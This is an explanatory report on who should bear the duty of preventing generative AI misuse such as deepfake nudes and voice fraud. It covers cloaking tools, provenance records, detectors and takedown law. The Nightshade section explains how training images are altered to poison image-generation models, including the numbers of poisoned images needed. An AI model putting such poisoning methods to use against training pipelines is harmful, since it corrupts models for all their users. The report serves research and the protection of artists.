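# Who should bear the burden of protecting people against generative AI misuse: individuals, platforms or model developers

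## How generated media harms people, and who could prevent it

Generative AI models produce pictures, sound, video or text on request. Generative misuse is the use of such a model to make media that harms a person who did not agree to it, or that deceives its audience. Examples include a nude picture generated from a stranger's holiday photograph and a phone call in a copy of a chief executive's voice. Several parties could prevent some of this: the person who makes the request, the people whose pictures and voices are used, the platforms (services such as social networks and video sites that host what users post), and the developers who train the models or offer them to the public. Lawmakers, courts and companies disagree about which of them should have the duty to do so. They disagree partly about facts, such as how well each kind of protection works, and partly about fairness.

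### Four kinds of misuse

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, authentic or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. In June 2026 police in Winnipeg, Canada, arrested a 17-year-old student and charged him with criminal harassment and the non-consensual distribution of intimate images, among other offences. A newly certified teacher had received many sexually explicit messages, some with AI-generated intimate images of her, as Macintosh (2026) reported in *Teen charged for bombarding city teacher with disturbing images*. Abusers once needed an authentic intimate picture or skill with editing software, but Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traces of Abuse* that they can now use any ordinary photograph from social media. They also cite a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual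 abuse in their lifetime, a figure that covers both authentic and generated images.

The Winnipeg teacher knew the pictures were false, but she still described a huge emotional toll and said she was anxious about teaching in the fall. Philosophers have asked why a picture that fools nobody should wrong anyone. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) works from a thought experiment that Carl Öhman devised in 2020. Someone makes a pornographic fake of a woman from pictures she posted herself, using technology that guarantees nobody else, including her, will ever know it exists. She suffers no distress or loss of reputation, yet Öhman expects most people to think the maker did wrong. Kirkpatrick argues that people have authority over the use of their own likeness and that the maker overrides it, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without breaking anything. He concedes that some readers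 will not share the intuition.

A fake sexual image that its maker keeps secret is a hard case. According to *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024), making a sexual likeness of someone already infringes their sexual privacy, before anybody shares it. Once the woman depicted or her colleagues have seen the image, it is humiliating even if nobody believes it is real.

Impersonation for fraud, by contrast, succeeds only if somebody believes it. On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of defrauding companies of $129 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The men allegedly used AI to pose as executives and attorneys, CBS News reports in *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*. According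 to the indictment, as retold in Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (2026), an employee of a New York investment bank received an email in October 2024 that read as though the chief executive had written it. It came with a nondisclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call, which would have given the employee a reason not to ask colleagues about it. Extradition requests for the three men are pending, and no court has yet tried the allegations. In such frauds, the impersonated executive may lose nothing, so any precaution the executive takes protects somebody else's money.

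Style mimicry means adapting a model on an artist's works so that it produces new images in that artist's style. In 2022 the American illustrator Hollie Mengert learned that a stranger had used 32 of her illustrations to adapt Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image generator, and had posted the result for anyone to use. The technology writer Andy Baio described her case in the article *Invasive Diffusion*. Even if nobody mistakes the output for the artist's own work, she loses control over how others use her style, and she may lose commissions if clients will accept the imitation. Copyright may not help her, because it protects particular works but not styles.

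Deceptive news and political media are meant to make the public believe something false. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received automated calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) groups the calls with other cases in which generators made convincing evidence cheap to fabricate. Fakes can also undermine genuine recordings. Kirkpatrick reviews the argument that recordings discourage lying, because a recording may contradict the liar, and that widespread fakes weaken this check. Other philosophers think the worry is overstated.

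Which remedies work against a harm depends on whether the harm relies on deception. A reliable label on a fake political recording, or a phone call to a chief executive who is being impersonated, corrects the false belief and prevents most of the damage. Labeling a nude picture of a student as synthetic doesn't stop her classmates from seeing it. Labels also do little for an artist whose clients knowingly buy a cheaper imitation of her work.

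### How a generator makes and edits pictures

Many image generators are diffusion models, which, according to Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) in *Who is Responsible?*, have overtaken earlier methods for photorealistic pictures. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a vast number of captioned images, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model until it can predict the noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits a written request remains. A user can adapt the model by continuing this training on a few more pictures, until it associates a new word with one face or one artist's style. To edit an uploaded picture, the model starts from a partly noised copy or takes the picture as an extra input, so it keeps much of the original while making the changes the user requested.

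Editing therefore requires only one photograph and no training, while the kind of style mimicry Mengert experienced requires a small collection of works and someone willing to train a model on them.

### One photograph, from posting to report

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps that a person who wanted a sexual fake of somebody had to take until recently: find a tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the picture in private, and post it publicly. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, combined these into a single public request. People can still take the steps separately, and looking at them that way shows more clearly who can intervene at each one.

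Suppose a student is deciding whether to post a graduation photograph on a social network. She can choose who sees it, although the platform sets the default audience. She can also alter it first with a cloak, a small change meant to stop AI models from learning from the image or editing it. She does not know who will copy the picture or which generator that person will use. Some people avoid the risk by keeping their photographs out of circulation, and schools in Australia and South Korea have let students take theirs out of the yearbook, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. But even if the student does this, friends and employers also post pictures of her.

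A classmate copies the photograph. To the platform, this looks like ordinary viewing, and if he takes a screenshot, the copy is made on his own phone. Only he knows what he wants it for. A platform can slow down software that collects pictures in bulk, but it can do almost nothing to stop someone with permission to view a photograph from making a single copy.

He then gives the photograph to a generator. If he uses a company's app or website, the company receives both the picture and the instruction. According to Wyss and colleagues, such a service will have his requests, the images he uploaded and downloaded, and his IP address, which identifies his internet connection. The company can refuse the request or close the account. It does not know who the woman is or whether she agreed, although a request to undress someone in a graduation photograph is by itself fairly strong evidence that she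 did not.

If he downloads an open-weight model instead, one whose parameters anyone can copy and run, the developer never learns of the request. Its best chance to act came before release, when it chose the training data and built in whatever safeguards the model has. Websites that host adapted models can still act after release. Ding and colleagues put the number of "deepfake" model versions on such sites at almost 35,000, most of them sexual.

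The app also depends on other firms, which are easily overlooked in a debate about individuals, platforms and developers. Ding and colleagues sort the technologies involved into 11 categories, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. They cite an audit of 85 "nudifier" websites, which turn clothed photographs into nude ones. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites. A hosting company is unlikely to look at individual pictures, but it can take a whole service offline.

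The classmate then uploads the result, perhaps to a different platform from the one the student used. This platform has his account details, his IP address and the time of the upload, and it can block, label, demote or remove the picture. It cannot easily tell whether the picture is authentic or whether she consented. Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known harmful files, so it does not help with a newly generated picture that nobody has listed yet. A signed record under C2PA, an open standard for showing where media came from, could show that a generator made the file, if the generator attached one and nobody removed it.

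People who see the picture can report it, or at least decline to pass it on. Friends of the woman pictured may know that it is false, but strangers usually can't tell. A viewer has far more power in a fraud, because the money doesn't move until an employee sends it. The bank employee can first call the chief executive on a number already in the company directory.

The student may be among the last to find out. Only she knows for certain that she did not consent, and she has to do most of the work of finding and reporting the copies. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act, a US federal law, has required platforms to remove reported intimate images, authentic or generated, within 48 hours. A platform that can remove an image may still not do so. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of X, conducted before the requirement took effect, in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to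 no removals over three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. Even after a removal, anyone who has the original photograph can generate another version and post it elsewhere.

If she goes to the police, a generated video gives them less evidence of who made it than a real one does. A secretly filmed video may show the couple's apartment, or a tattoo on the man who filmed it. Wyss and colleagues observe that anyone with an internet connection could have made a synthetic video, since her photographs were online. The generator's records might identify the maker, but investigators generally need a suspect before they can find out which generator he used.

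Prevention is difficult throughout this chain because different parties hold the relevant facts. The student knows that she did not consent, the generator's operator knows what edit somebody requested, and the platform knows which account posted the result. A company that runs both the generator and the platform, as with Grok on X, knows both the request and the account, but it still has to infer the lack of consent or ask the student.

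### What "bearing the burden" can mean

People who argue about the burden may have any of four things in mind, and they can agree about one while disagreeing about another.

Taking a precaution means doing something that makes the harm less likely, such as cloaking a photograph, screening uploads or training a model to refuse. The person or organization that takes a precaution often isn't the one that pays for it. A university laboratory may write a cloaking program and give it away, so the artist who runs it pays nothing but spends time and loses some image quality. A developer that has to build safeguards may recover the expense from subscribers. Honest users may also bear some of the burden, because the safeguards sometimes block their harmless requests.

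Proving that harm occurred also takes work, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any budget. Victims may have to prove that a picture is false, pursue its removal and respond each time it comes back, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). Legislators could shift some of that work to others by requiring platforms to take a picture down first and let the uploader object afterwards, or by requiring developers to show that their safeguards were adequate. In Arkansas, the attorney general may sue the provider or developer of an image generator that lacked "reasonable safeguards", and the outcome could depend on which side has to prove what was reasonable.

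A 2026 Minnesota law lets the state fine companies whose tools enable users to create nude images of real people. A federal judge declined to suspend it while a lawsuit by xAI, Grok's developer, continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The law also allows victims to sue the providers, as Sunil (2026) reported in *New Minnesota law bans AI ‘nudification’ apps*. A fine punishes the company and may deter others, while a successful lawsuit compensates the person pictured after prevention has failed.

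The Take It Down Act splits the burden. The platform must remove a picture at its own expense, but only after someone has found and reported it, and the person who published it faces prosecution. Most American state laws focus on that person. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them and found five that explicitly target technology companies or their products.

Some people argue that those at risk should have the main duty to protect themselves, because they care most about the outcome and can act before anyone copies their pictures. Others would give the main duty to platforms, because harmful media reaches most of its audience through them and they can take it down. A third group would give it to model developers, arguing that a safeguard in the model can prevent a harmful picture from being made and that developers should be liable when their safeguards fail. A fourth group would hold only the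 misuser responsible, because he chose to do harm with a tool that many people use lawfully.

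## The case for tools that let individuals protect themselves

Much of the argument for self-protection comes from a computer science laboratory at the University of Chicago. In 2020 Ben Zhao, Heather Zheng and their colleagues published Fawkes, a program that alters photographs of faces to defeat facial recognition. Kim Van Deun, a fantasy artist, found it while looking for a way to protect the photographs of herself on her website. She wrote to ask the laboratory whether it could protect her art too, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. Zhao remembers wondering, "Why does art need protection?", in University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Once he understood that she meant protection from image generators, the laboratory built Glaze, a free program that alters artworks to guard against style mimicry, and released it in March 2023.

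*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the program, described the choice artists faced at the time. They could keep posting samples of their work, knowing that a stranger with a cheap graphics card could adapt a model on as few as 20 of them in under 20 minutes. Or they could take the samples down and lose their main way of finding clients. Of the artists in the paper's survey who posted work online, 53% had already cut back or expected to, and more than half of those thought this would significantly affect their careers.

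Lawsuits and regulation might eventually protect artists better, but Shan and colleagues pointed out that both can take years and are hard to enforce across borders. Developers had trained their models on billions of pictures from the web without asking the people who made them, and many artists in the survey minded this more than the existence of AI art. One artist would have had "no problem" with AI art if the companies had asked permission and paid.

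An artist can use a cloak without anyone's agreement. She runs the program on her own computer before posting a picture, and she doesn't need to know who will copy it or what country they live in.

Zhao's team has always told users that a future method could strip the protection from pictures they have already posted, but it still considers a cloak worthwhile if it makes copying harder or less faithful. The team offers the program for free but keeps its source code private to "raise the bar" for attackers, according to its website, the Glaze Project. People lock bicycles for much the same reason, although a determined thief can cut the lock. Unlike a thief, who has to beat the lock that is on the bicycle today, a copier can save a cloaked picture and wait for a better way to remove the cloak.

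All this supports giving people effective tools, but it doesn't show that they should have the main duty to protect themselves, and Zhao and Zheng don't claim that they should. Both think artists' livelihoods will ultimately depend on clearer copyright law and new legislation, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. One argument for putting the duty on individuals is that only the artist knows which pictures matter to her and how much visible damage she will accept. But she would still be working to prevent a wrong that somebody else commits, even though research grants pay for Glaze and for the servers behind WebGlaze, a browser version for artists without a powerful computer.

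### Asking crawlers to stay away

Before cloaks existed, artists who wanted to keep their work out of training data could do little more than ask companies not to use it. Companies collect pictures with crawlers, programs that visit websites and download what they find. A site's owner can use robots.txt, a plain text file, to list crawlers by name and state which parts of the site each one may visit. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) prints a sample file that allows Google's search crawler everywhere, bars OpenAI's GPTBot, which gathers training data, from the whole site, and keeps most other crawlers out of a single folder. With a file like this, an artist can refuse to supply training data and still appear in search results.

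Site owners originally used robots.txt to reduce the load on their servers. The file can't block a crawler, so the company that runs the crawler decides whether to comply with it. Liu and colleagues watched crawlers on their own test sites and found that most large AI companies' crawlers complied, but ByteDance's did not.

Even a crawler that follows these requests may miss one. The site's owner controls the file, so an artist who posts on somebody else's platform may be unable to edit it. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that a crawler that finds her picture through a link on another website will not read the instructions on the original site. Spawning offers an alternative, ai.txt, which software should read when it downloads a picture, so that owners can change their minds about pictures already on a company's list. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site,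 proposed a "noai" tag for a web page's code. Both still work only if whoever collects the pictures chooses to honor them.

When Zhao's team released Nightshade, its second tool, it described opt-out lists as "unverifiable and unenforceable" (MediaNama, 2024). An artist cannot check whether a company honored her request, and a hobbyist who saves 20 pictures by hand will never check the list. A cloak is part of the picture, so it stays with the picture when someone copies it.

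### How Glaze disguises a style

An image generator contains a feature extractor, which converts a picture into a long list of numbers called features. These record the objects in the picture, where they are, the colors and the style. Cloaks work because a pixel change so small that people hardly notice it can alter the features considerably.

Earlier cloaks for faces changed the features a model extracts from an image without targeting any in particular. This can work against facial recognition, where the features mostly represent identity. An image generator's features must hold enough information to rebuild the whole picture, so an untargeted cloak wastes much of its effect on the shapes and positions of objects. When Shan and colleagues adapted the face cloak Fawkes to artworks, only 41% of artists' ratings counted the protection as successful. They therefore designed Glaze to focus on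 style, which it does in three steps.

First, the program chooses a target style. It averages the features of the artist's works, does the same for a large set of other styles, and measures how far each one is from hers. It then picks at random from the styles between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A similar style would be a poor choice because an Impressionist whose work a model misclassified as Fauvism might see little difference in the imitations.

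Next, an existing image model repaints the artwork in the target style while keeping its subject and composition. This copy is not posted but serves as a guide, because it differs from the original mainly in style.

Finally, the program searches for a faint change to the original that brings its features close to those of the repainted copy. Shan and colleagues write the task as:

minimize over δ: Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ), subject to |δ| < p

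Here x is the original artwork, T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is x repainted in that style. The cloak, δ, is the small amounts the program adds to the pixels, so the artist posts x + δ. Φ is the feature extractor, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. |δ| measures how visible the cloak is to people, and p is the most visibility the artist will allow.

The program measures the cloak's visibility with LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two images look to a person. It minimizes the squared distance between the features plus a penalty, α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0). The penalty is zero while the cloak stays within the limit p and grows once the cloak exceeds it, and α sets how heavily the penalty counts. The program makes 500 rounds of small adjustments, which in the team's tests took a little over a minute on a powerful graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary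 processor. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who runs her work through both Nightshade and Glaze, told Scientific American that a single image can take hours.

The Glaze Project gives the example of a realistic charcoal portrait that, once cloaked, has features that to a model resemble those of an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. A model fine-tuned on an artist's cloaked pictures will associate that artist's name with the wrong style.

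Even a weak cloak can help against an image generator, because the generator's output varies continuously. The cloak may still put thick Van Gogh brushstrokes into what should have been a realistic portrait, making the image of little use to someone who wants a faithful imitation. A weak cloak often has no effect on a facial recognition system, which returns one name or another.

### How artists judged Glaze in 2023

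Shan and colleagues relied mainly on artists to evaluate the program, because whether an imitation captures a painter's style is a matter of judgment. Four working artists each lent them between 26 and 34 unpublished pieces, and the team took works by 195 historical painters from a public collection. They adapted image generators to each artist's pictures, with and without cloaks, and used the generators to produce imitations. Participants saw four imitations beside four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The main survey had 1,156 participants from the artist community.

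When Stable Diffusion imitated art without a cloak, fewer than 5% of ratings counted the style as protected. With a cloak at the standard visibility limit of 0.05, about 93% did. Similarly, an automated classifier placed about 96% of the imitations of cloaked art outside the artist's own genre.

The team also showed participants originals next to cloaked versions and asked whether they would post the cloaked one on their own website. More than 92% were willing at the standard limit, and almost a third at four times that limit, where the change is obvious. Many already posted low-resolution or watermarked copies, and one was ready to "sacrifice a bit image quality for protection."

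Most artists have years of unprotected work online, so the team ran a harder test in a follow-up survey of 151 participants. When only a quarter of the pictures used to adapt the model had cloaks, participants still rated the protection as successful 87.2% of the time. Some artists could reach that proportion fairly soon, since over 40% of those with work online expected to add more than a quarter as much again within a year. But the result applies only if the copier uses old and new pictures together. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that someone could imitate an established artist from older work alone, and Glaze cannot protect pictures that people downloaded before its release.

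These results come from a team testing its own tool. Participants heard about the survey through artists' professional networks, and the team asked them how well the protection had worked, which may have encouraged generous answers. Participants also counted an ugly imitation as a success even if some of the style came through. That is reasonable for an artist worried about lost commissions, but less so for one who objects to any imitation. The team tried several ways of removing the cloak, including added noise and compression, and ratings stayed above 85%. Other researchers have since published stronger attacks, and at least one worked well enough against an early version that the team updated the program.

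### Nightshade and the price of unlicensed pictures

Glaze disguises an artist's style to protect her against someone who fine-tunes a model on her work. It has little effect on a company that trains a general model on hundreds of millions of pictures, of which hers are a tiny fraction. For that case the laboratory developed Nightshade, a poisoning tool that alters images so that a model trained on them learns wrong associations for a word such as "dog", which corrupts the results for everyone who uses that word in a prompt.

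Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that poisoning a large training set takes far fewer altered pictures than the millions researchers had generally assumed, because few of the pictures in the set relate to any one word. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns they examined each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures.

The simplest way to poison the word "dog" is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This works with 500 to 1,000 examples, but software that compares captions with pictures catches most of them. Nightshade starts with a real photograph of a dog and an accurate caption. It generates a typical picture of a cat, then finds a faint change to the photograph that brings its features close to the cat's, much as Glaze does with a repainted artwork. A person still sees a correctly captioned dog, but a model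 trained on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when asked for dogs. In the team's experiments, about 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough, and the damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning 250 words in one model also worsened its pictures for unrelated requests.

Those experiments were small by industry standards. In most of them, the team continued training a finished model on 100,000 new images, so 100 poisoned images made up 0.1% of the new data. For a model trained from scratch on a million images, the number of poisoned images needed rose in proportion to the number of clean images of the same subject, at about 2% of that number. If that ratio holds at larger scale, poisoning a word with 240,000 clean images would take nearly 5,000 poisoned ones. A single artist is unlikely to manage that, and Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate,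 with a studio such as Disney poisoning "Cinderella" while others poison "Mermaid".

Zhao's team says it wants to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures until paying artists becomes the better option. Zhao likened this to putting hot sauce in your lunch so nobody steals it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The deterrent could work even if developers learn to spot poisoned pictures, because they would then discard those pictures, as the artist asked. Like Glaze, Nightshade does nothing about pictures that companies have already collected, as team member Shawn Shan confirmed to The Markup (2023).

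Poisoning also raises a moral problem that cloaking one's own style does not, because it affects the model's users as well as its developer. Someone who asks a poisoned model for a dog and gets a cat has usually not taken anyone's work. The artist can reply that the developer chose to use pictures without permission and is responsible for the quality of its product.

### Cloaks for faces and photographs

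Like Glaze, cloaks that stop somebody from adapting a model to one person's face corrupt what the model learns. Editing a photograph involves no training, so a cloak against editing has to disrupt the edit itself.

AI image editors usually compress a photograph into a compact code, add noise to the code, and then remove the noise to produce the edited image. PhotoGuard, a cloak from 2023, alters the photograph so that its code holds as little information as possible, which should leave the editor with little to work from. Other cloaks interfere with the model's predictions as it removes the noise. With either kind, one uncloaked photograph is enough to defeat the protection, so a student who cloaks nine photographs out of ten can still have the tenth edited. An artist, by contrast, may spoil an imitation of her work by cloaking only a quarter of her portfolio.

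Cloaks of this kind are meant to steer the editor toward a wrong result, but Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VOID* that diffusion models, which are built to remove noise, tend to remove the cloak along with it. Qiu and colleagues examined 24 earlier cloaks and found that the code of a protected picture stayed close to the original's. At a setting suited to heavy editing, the noise that the editor adds reduces the cloak's signal to about a fifth of its initial strength. The person's face then reappears in the edited picture.

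Their own cloak, VOID, makes the editing process break down instead of redirecting it. The part of the model that compresses a photograph into a code produces a best estimate of that code and a range of uncertainty around it, then draws the code at random from that range. Across five models, the uncertainty was about eight times as sensitive to small changes in the picture as the estimate was. VOID therefore widens the uncertainty as far as it can, which scrambles the code. It also weakens the signal that steers the picture toward the user's request. It changes only the half of the image where people are least likely to notice, mostly heavily textured areas.

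Qiu and colleagues measured the damage with a standard statistical score of how much two sets of images differ. A higher score means a more thoroughly ruined imitation. VOID averaged 365 across six editing and adaptation methods, compared with 113 for the best earlier cloak. Many of the outputs were pure noise. The team also tried to undo the cloak by retraining the whole editor. This took about two hours and 79 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has, and the pictures still came out badly blurred. This is fairly good evidence that a cloak can make misuse harder.

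A cloak also has to work on whichever generator the copier picks, and VOID did less well on this. Qiu and colleagues made their cloaks with an old version of Stable Diffusion and tested them on two newer models from the FLUX family. The scores fell to 105 and 87, and the edited pictures had distorted colors and shapes instead of turning into noise. The team considers these pictures unusable, but it ran no study with human viewers, so it is unclear how often a classmate would still recognize the woman in them. The team also did not test the editors built into chatbots such as Grok.

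VOID takes almost four minutes per picture on a data-center processor, and its developers have tested it only on still images, so it is not a proven defense against voice cloning. They expect future attacks may weaken it. They also warn that if many people cloak their pictures, people who collect training data legitimately will have to spend more on filtering. Qiu and colleagues call VOID "one defensive layer" and say it should complement consent rules, provenance records and platform safeguards.

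## The case for duties on platforms

Cloaking software helps only people who know about the risk and run it before posting their images. A platform can also protect people who have never heard of image generators, and it can still act after a fake has been made.

Harm usually grows with the audience. A boy who keeps a fake nude of a classmate on his phone may already wrong her, but he hurts her far more if the whole school sees it. Political fakes have no effect without an audience. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread online in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote, and he lost. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this as a case of deepfake audio influencing an election, though he might have lost anyway.

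A few companies control much of the distribution of deepfakes. In May 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, wrote to 15 major platform companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, about their duties (FTC, 2026). A regulator can watch 15 companies far more easily than tens of thousands of deepfake models.

A developer can refuse requests only on its own service, but a social network can remove a fake made with any generator, whether a commercial chatbot, an open-weight model on someone's laptop, or an app whose owner is beyond the reach of American courts.

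Platforms can act quickly when they have an incentive. In the United States, a platform that ignores a valid copyright complaint may have to pay damages, and in the 2024 audit X acted quickly only on copyright complaints. X was apparently able to remove the sexual pictures too, but lacked the incentive that a law can provide.

The argument is weaker for misuse that bypasses platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2024 survey in which sexual deepfakes in schools spread through social media in over 60% of cases. But boys have also shown such pictures to each other in the lunchroom and on the school bus, where no platform can remove them. In Hong Kong, a multinational company lost $25.6 million to fraud after an employee joined a video conference in which every other participant was fake. Nobody had posted anything, so a social network's duty to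 check posts would not have helped.

When a picture reaches a platform, the company can read any metadata that came with it, run software that estimates whether it is synthetic, compare it with a list of known harmful files, or wait for someone to report it.

### Signed records of a file's history

Under the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's (C2PA) standard, the record attached to a file is called a manifest. Companies present manifests to the public as Content Credentials. A manifest has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which connects the assertions to whoever signs the record; and a digital signature, which makes later tampering detectable (C2PA, 2025).

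Every manifest must contain an assertion about what somebody did to the file, such as creating or editing it. When a generator makes a video, the manifest records a "created" action and a code for media produced by a trained algorithm. If a newspaper crops a photograph from a C2PA camera, its manifest records the crop and points back to the original, so a reader can follow the file's history. A manifest can also include the prompt given to the generator.

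The other compulsory assertion ties the manifest to the file with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one pixel produces a completely different one. Hash functions of this kind are designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string.

To check a manifest, software recalculates the hash from the file and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they match, nobody has changed the file since the manifest was signed. The software then uses the signer's public key, a number that anyone may know, to confirm that nobody has altered the manifest either. Finally, it checks that an authority on C2PA's trust list issued the signer's certificate. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a website is genuine.

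A manifest that passes all these checks may still contain false statements. C2PA acknowledges that the checks show only that a trusted party signed the manifest and that it belongs to the file. A camera could also correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

Any alteration to a picture changes its hash, so the match breaks when social networks shrink and compress pictures, as they routinely do. Many networks also discard the manifest along with other hidden data. C2PA's guidance for software makers describes how to recover a lost manifest. The publisher of a picture can store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and add a watermark, an imperceptible signal in the picture itself, that contains an identification number. Anyone who later finds the picture without its manifest can read the number from the watermark and look up the stored copy.

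A forger could copy the watermark from a genuine photograph onto a fake, so that a search for the fake would return the genuine photograph's record. To guard against this, the manifest can include a fingerprint of the original picture. Unlike a cryptographic hash, this fingerprint stays nearly the same when somebody resizes the picture. If a picture's fingerprint does not match the one in the manifest, the record belongs to a different picture. Software can also search the repository by fingerprint when a picture has no watermark. These searches return near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the pictures.

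In one of C2PA's hypothetical scenarios, Mallory takes a citizen journalist's old video of civil unrest and replaces its manifest with his own to pass it off as recent. A news producer searches by the video's fingerprint, finds the journalist's manifest in a repository, and sees that its time stamp is years older than Mallory's.

The journalist's record could be found because she had chosen to store it. Provenance is voluntary under the C2PA standard, and someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that attaches no record. A platform therefore can't treat a missing manifest as evidence that a picture is authentic or fake. Manifests are most useful for proving the origin of honest work and marking the output of large commercial generators, but only if platforms display them, and audits suggest they often don't.

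### Detectors and the arithmetic of false alarms

For unmarked files, a platform can use a classifier, a model trained on many authentic and generated pictures to score how likely a new picture is to be generated. The platform chooses the score at which it flags a picture. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic pictures.

Detectors need no cooperation from the generator or the person who posts, which makes them attractive for finding deliberate deception. But when most posts are authentic, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Take an invented example in which users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are AI-made. A detector catches 95% of the AI-made posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

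- Correct flags: 95% of 10,000, or 9,500
- Wrong flags: 5% of 990,000, or 49,500
- Share of flags that are correct: 9,500 / 59,000, or about 16%

If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would take down about five authentic posts for every AI-made one. The detector could still help human reviewers by cutting the posts they have to check from a million to 59,000, while missing only 500 of the AI-made ones. Even that may be too many for a very large platform to review by hand.

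If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of authentic posts, it would make 4,950 wrong flags, and about 66% of all its flags would be correct. A larger share of AI-made posts can matter just as much. If half of the million posts were AI-made, the original detector would flag 475,000 posts correctly and 25,000 wrongly, so 95% of its flags would be correct.

As generated pictures become more common, a detector's flag becomes better evidence that a picture is synthetic but less useful for finding misuse, because most generated pictures may be harmless, such as birthday cards and jokes. A platform could look for non-consensual intimate imagery by detecting nudity instead, but no detector can determine from the pixels whether the person shown consented.

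### Matching pictures that somebody has already identified

Hash matching lets a platform check uploads without judging each picture from scratch, by comparing each upload's hash with the hashes of pictures already identified as harmful. A cryptographic hash would miss a copy saved at slightly lower quality, so platforms often use perceptual hashes, the kind of fingerprint C2PA uses to find lost manifests.

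A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight gray squares. It writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others, which gives 64 digits. Compressing the picture usually changes only a few of them. The platform might count two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in no more than five digits. A higher limit would catch more edited copies, but it would also match more pictures that only look alike.

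Companies can share these lists of hashes without sharing the pictures. Someone who fears that an intimate image will spread can have it listed in advance through StopNCII, a service that passes hashes to participating platforms. Matching helps a victim when someone keeps uploading the same file, because she has to establish only once that she didn't consent, but it won't stop an abuser who generates a new picture each time.

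### Removal on request under the Take It Down Act

None of these technologies can determine whether the person pictured consented, so platforms also need reports from victims. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a federal law enacted in May 2025, requires platforms to act on these reports and makes publishing the pictures a crime.

The Act's criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly publishes an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. A generated picture counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the picture caused it, including psychological harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime if the aim is to intimidate, extort or distress someone. The Act does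 not criminalise making a fake of an adult and showing it to nobody, as in Öhman's thought experiment.

The part about platforms applies to a website or app that "serves the public" and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content", in the Act's words as the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) quotes them. Such a platform must offer a clear way to request removal. The person in the picture, or somebody she authorizes, has to send a written request with:

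- a signature
- enough information for the platform to find the picture
- a brief statement of her good-faith belief that the picture is non-consensual, with any relevant information
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to take the picture down. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

Under this procedure, the victim doesn't have to prove that a picture is false or get a court order. The Act also protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. A platform that wrongly leaves a picture up risks a penalty, so removing it is the safest choice. Critics worry that platforms will therefore take down lawful posts too.

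The Act's duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so a platform could remove a reported file and leave up a cropped version, or a second fake made from the same photograph, until the victim reports those too. The Act also does nothing for a victim who doesn't know the pictures exist. One of the best reasons to give platforms a duty is that they can act for people who are unaware of the danger, but Congress required platforms only to respond to requests.

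The FTC began enforcing the platform rules on May 19, 2026, and opened a website for complaints about companies that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. The penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). In its guidance, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC tells platforms to make requests easy to track, such as by giving each one a report number. A victim could then show when the 48 hours began.

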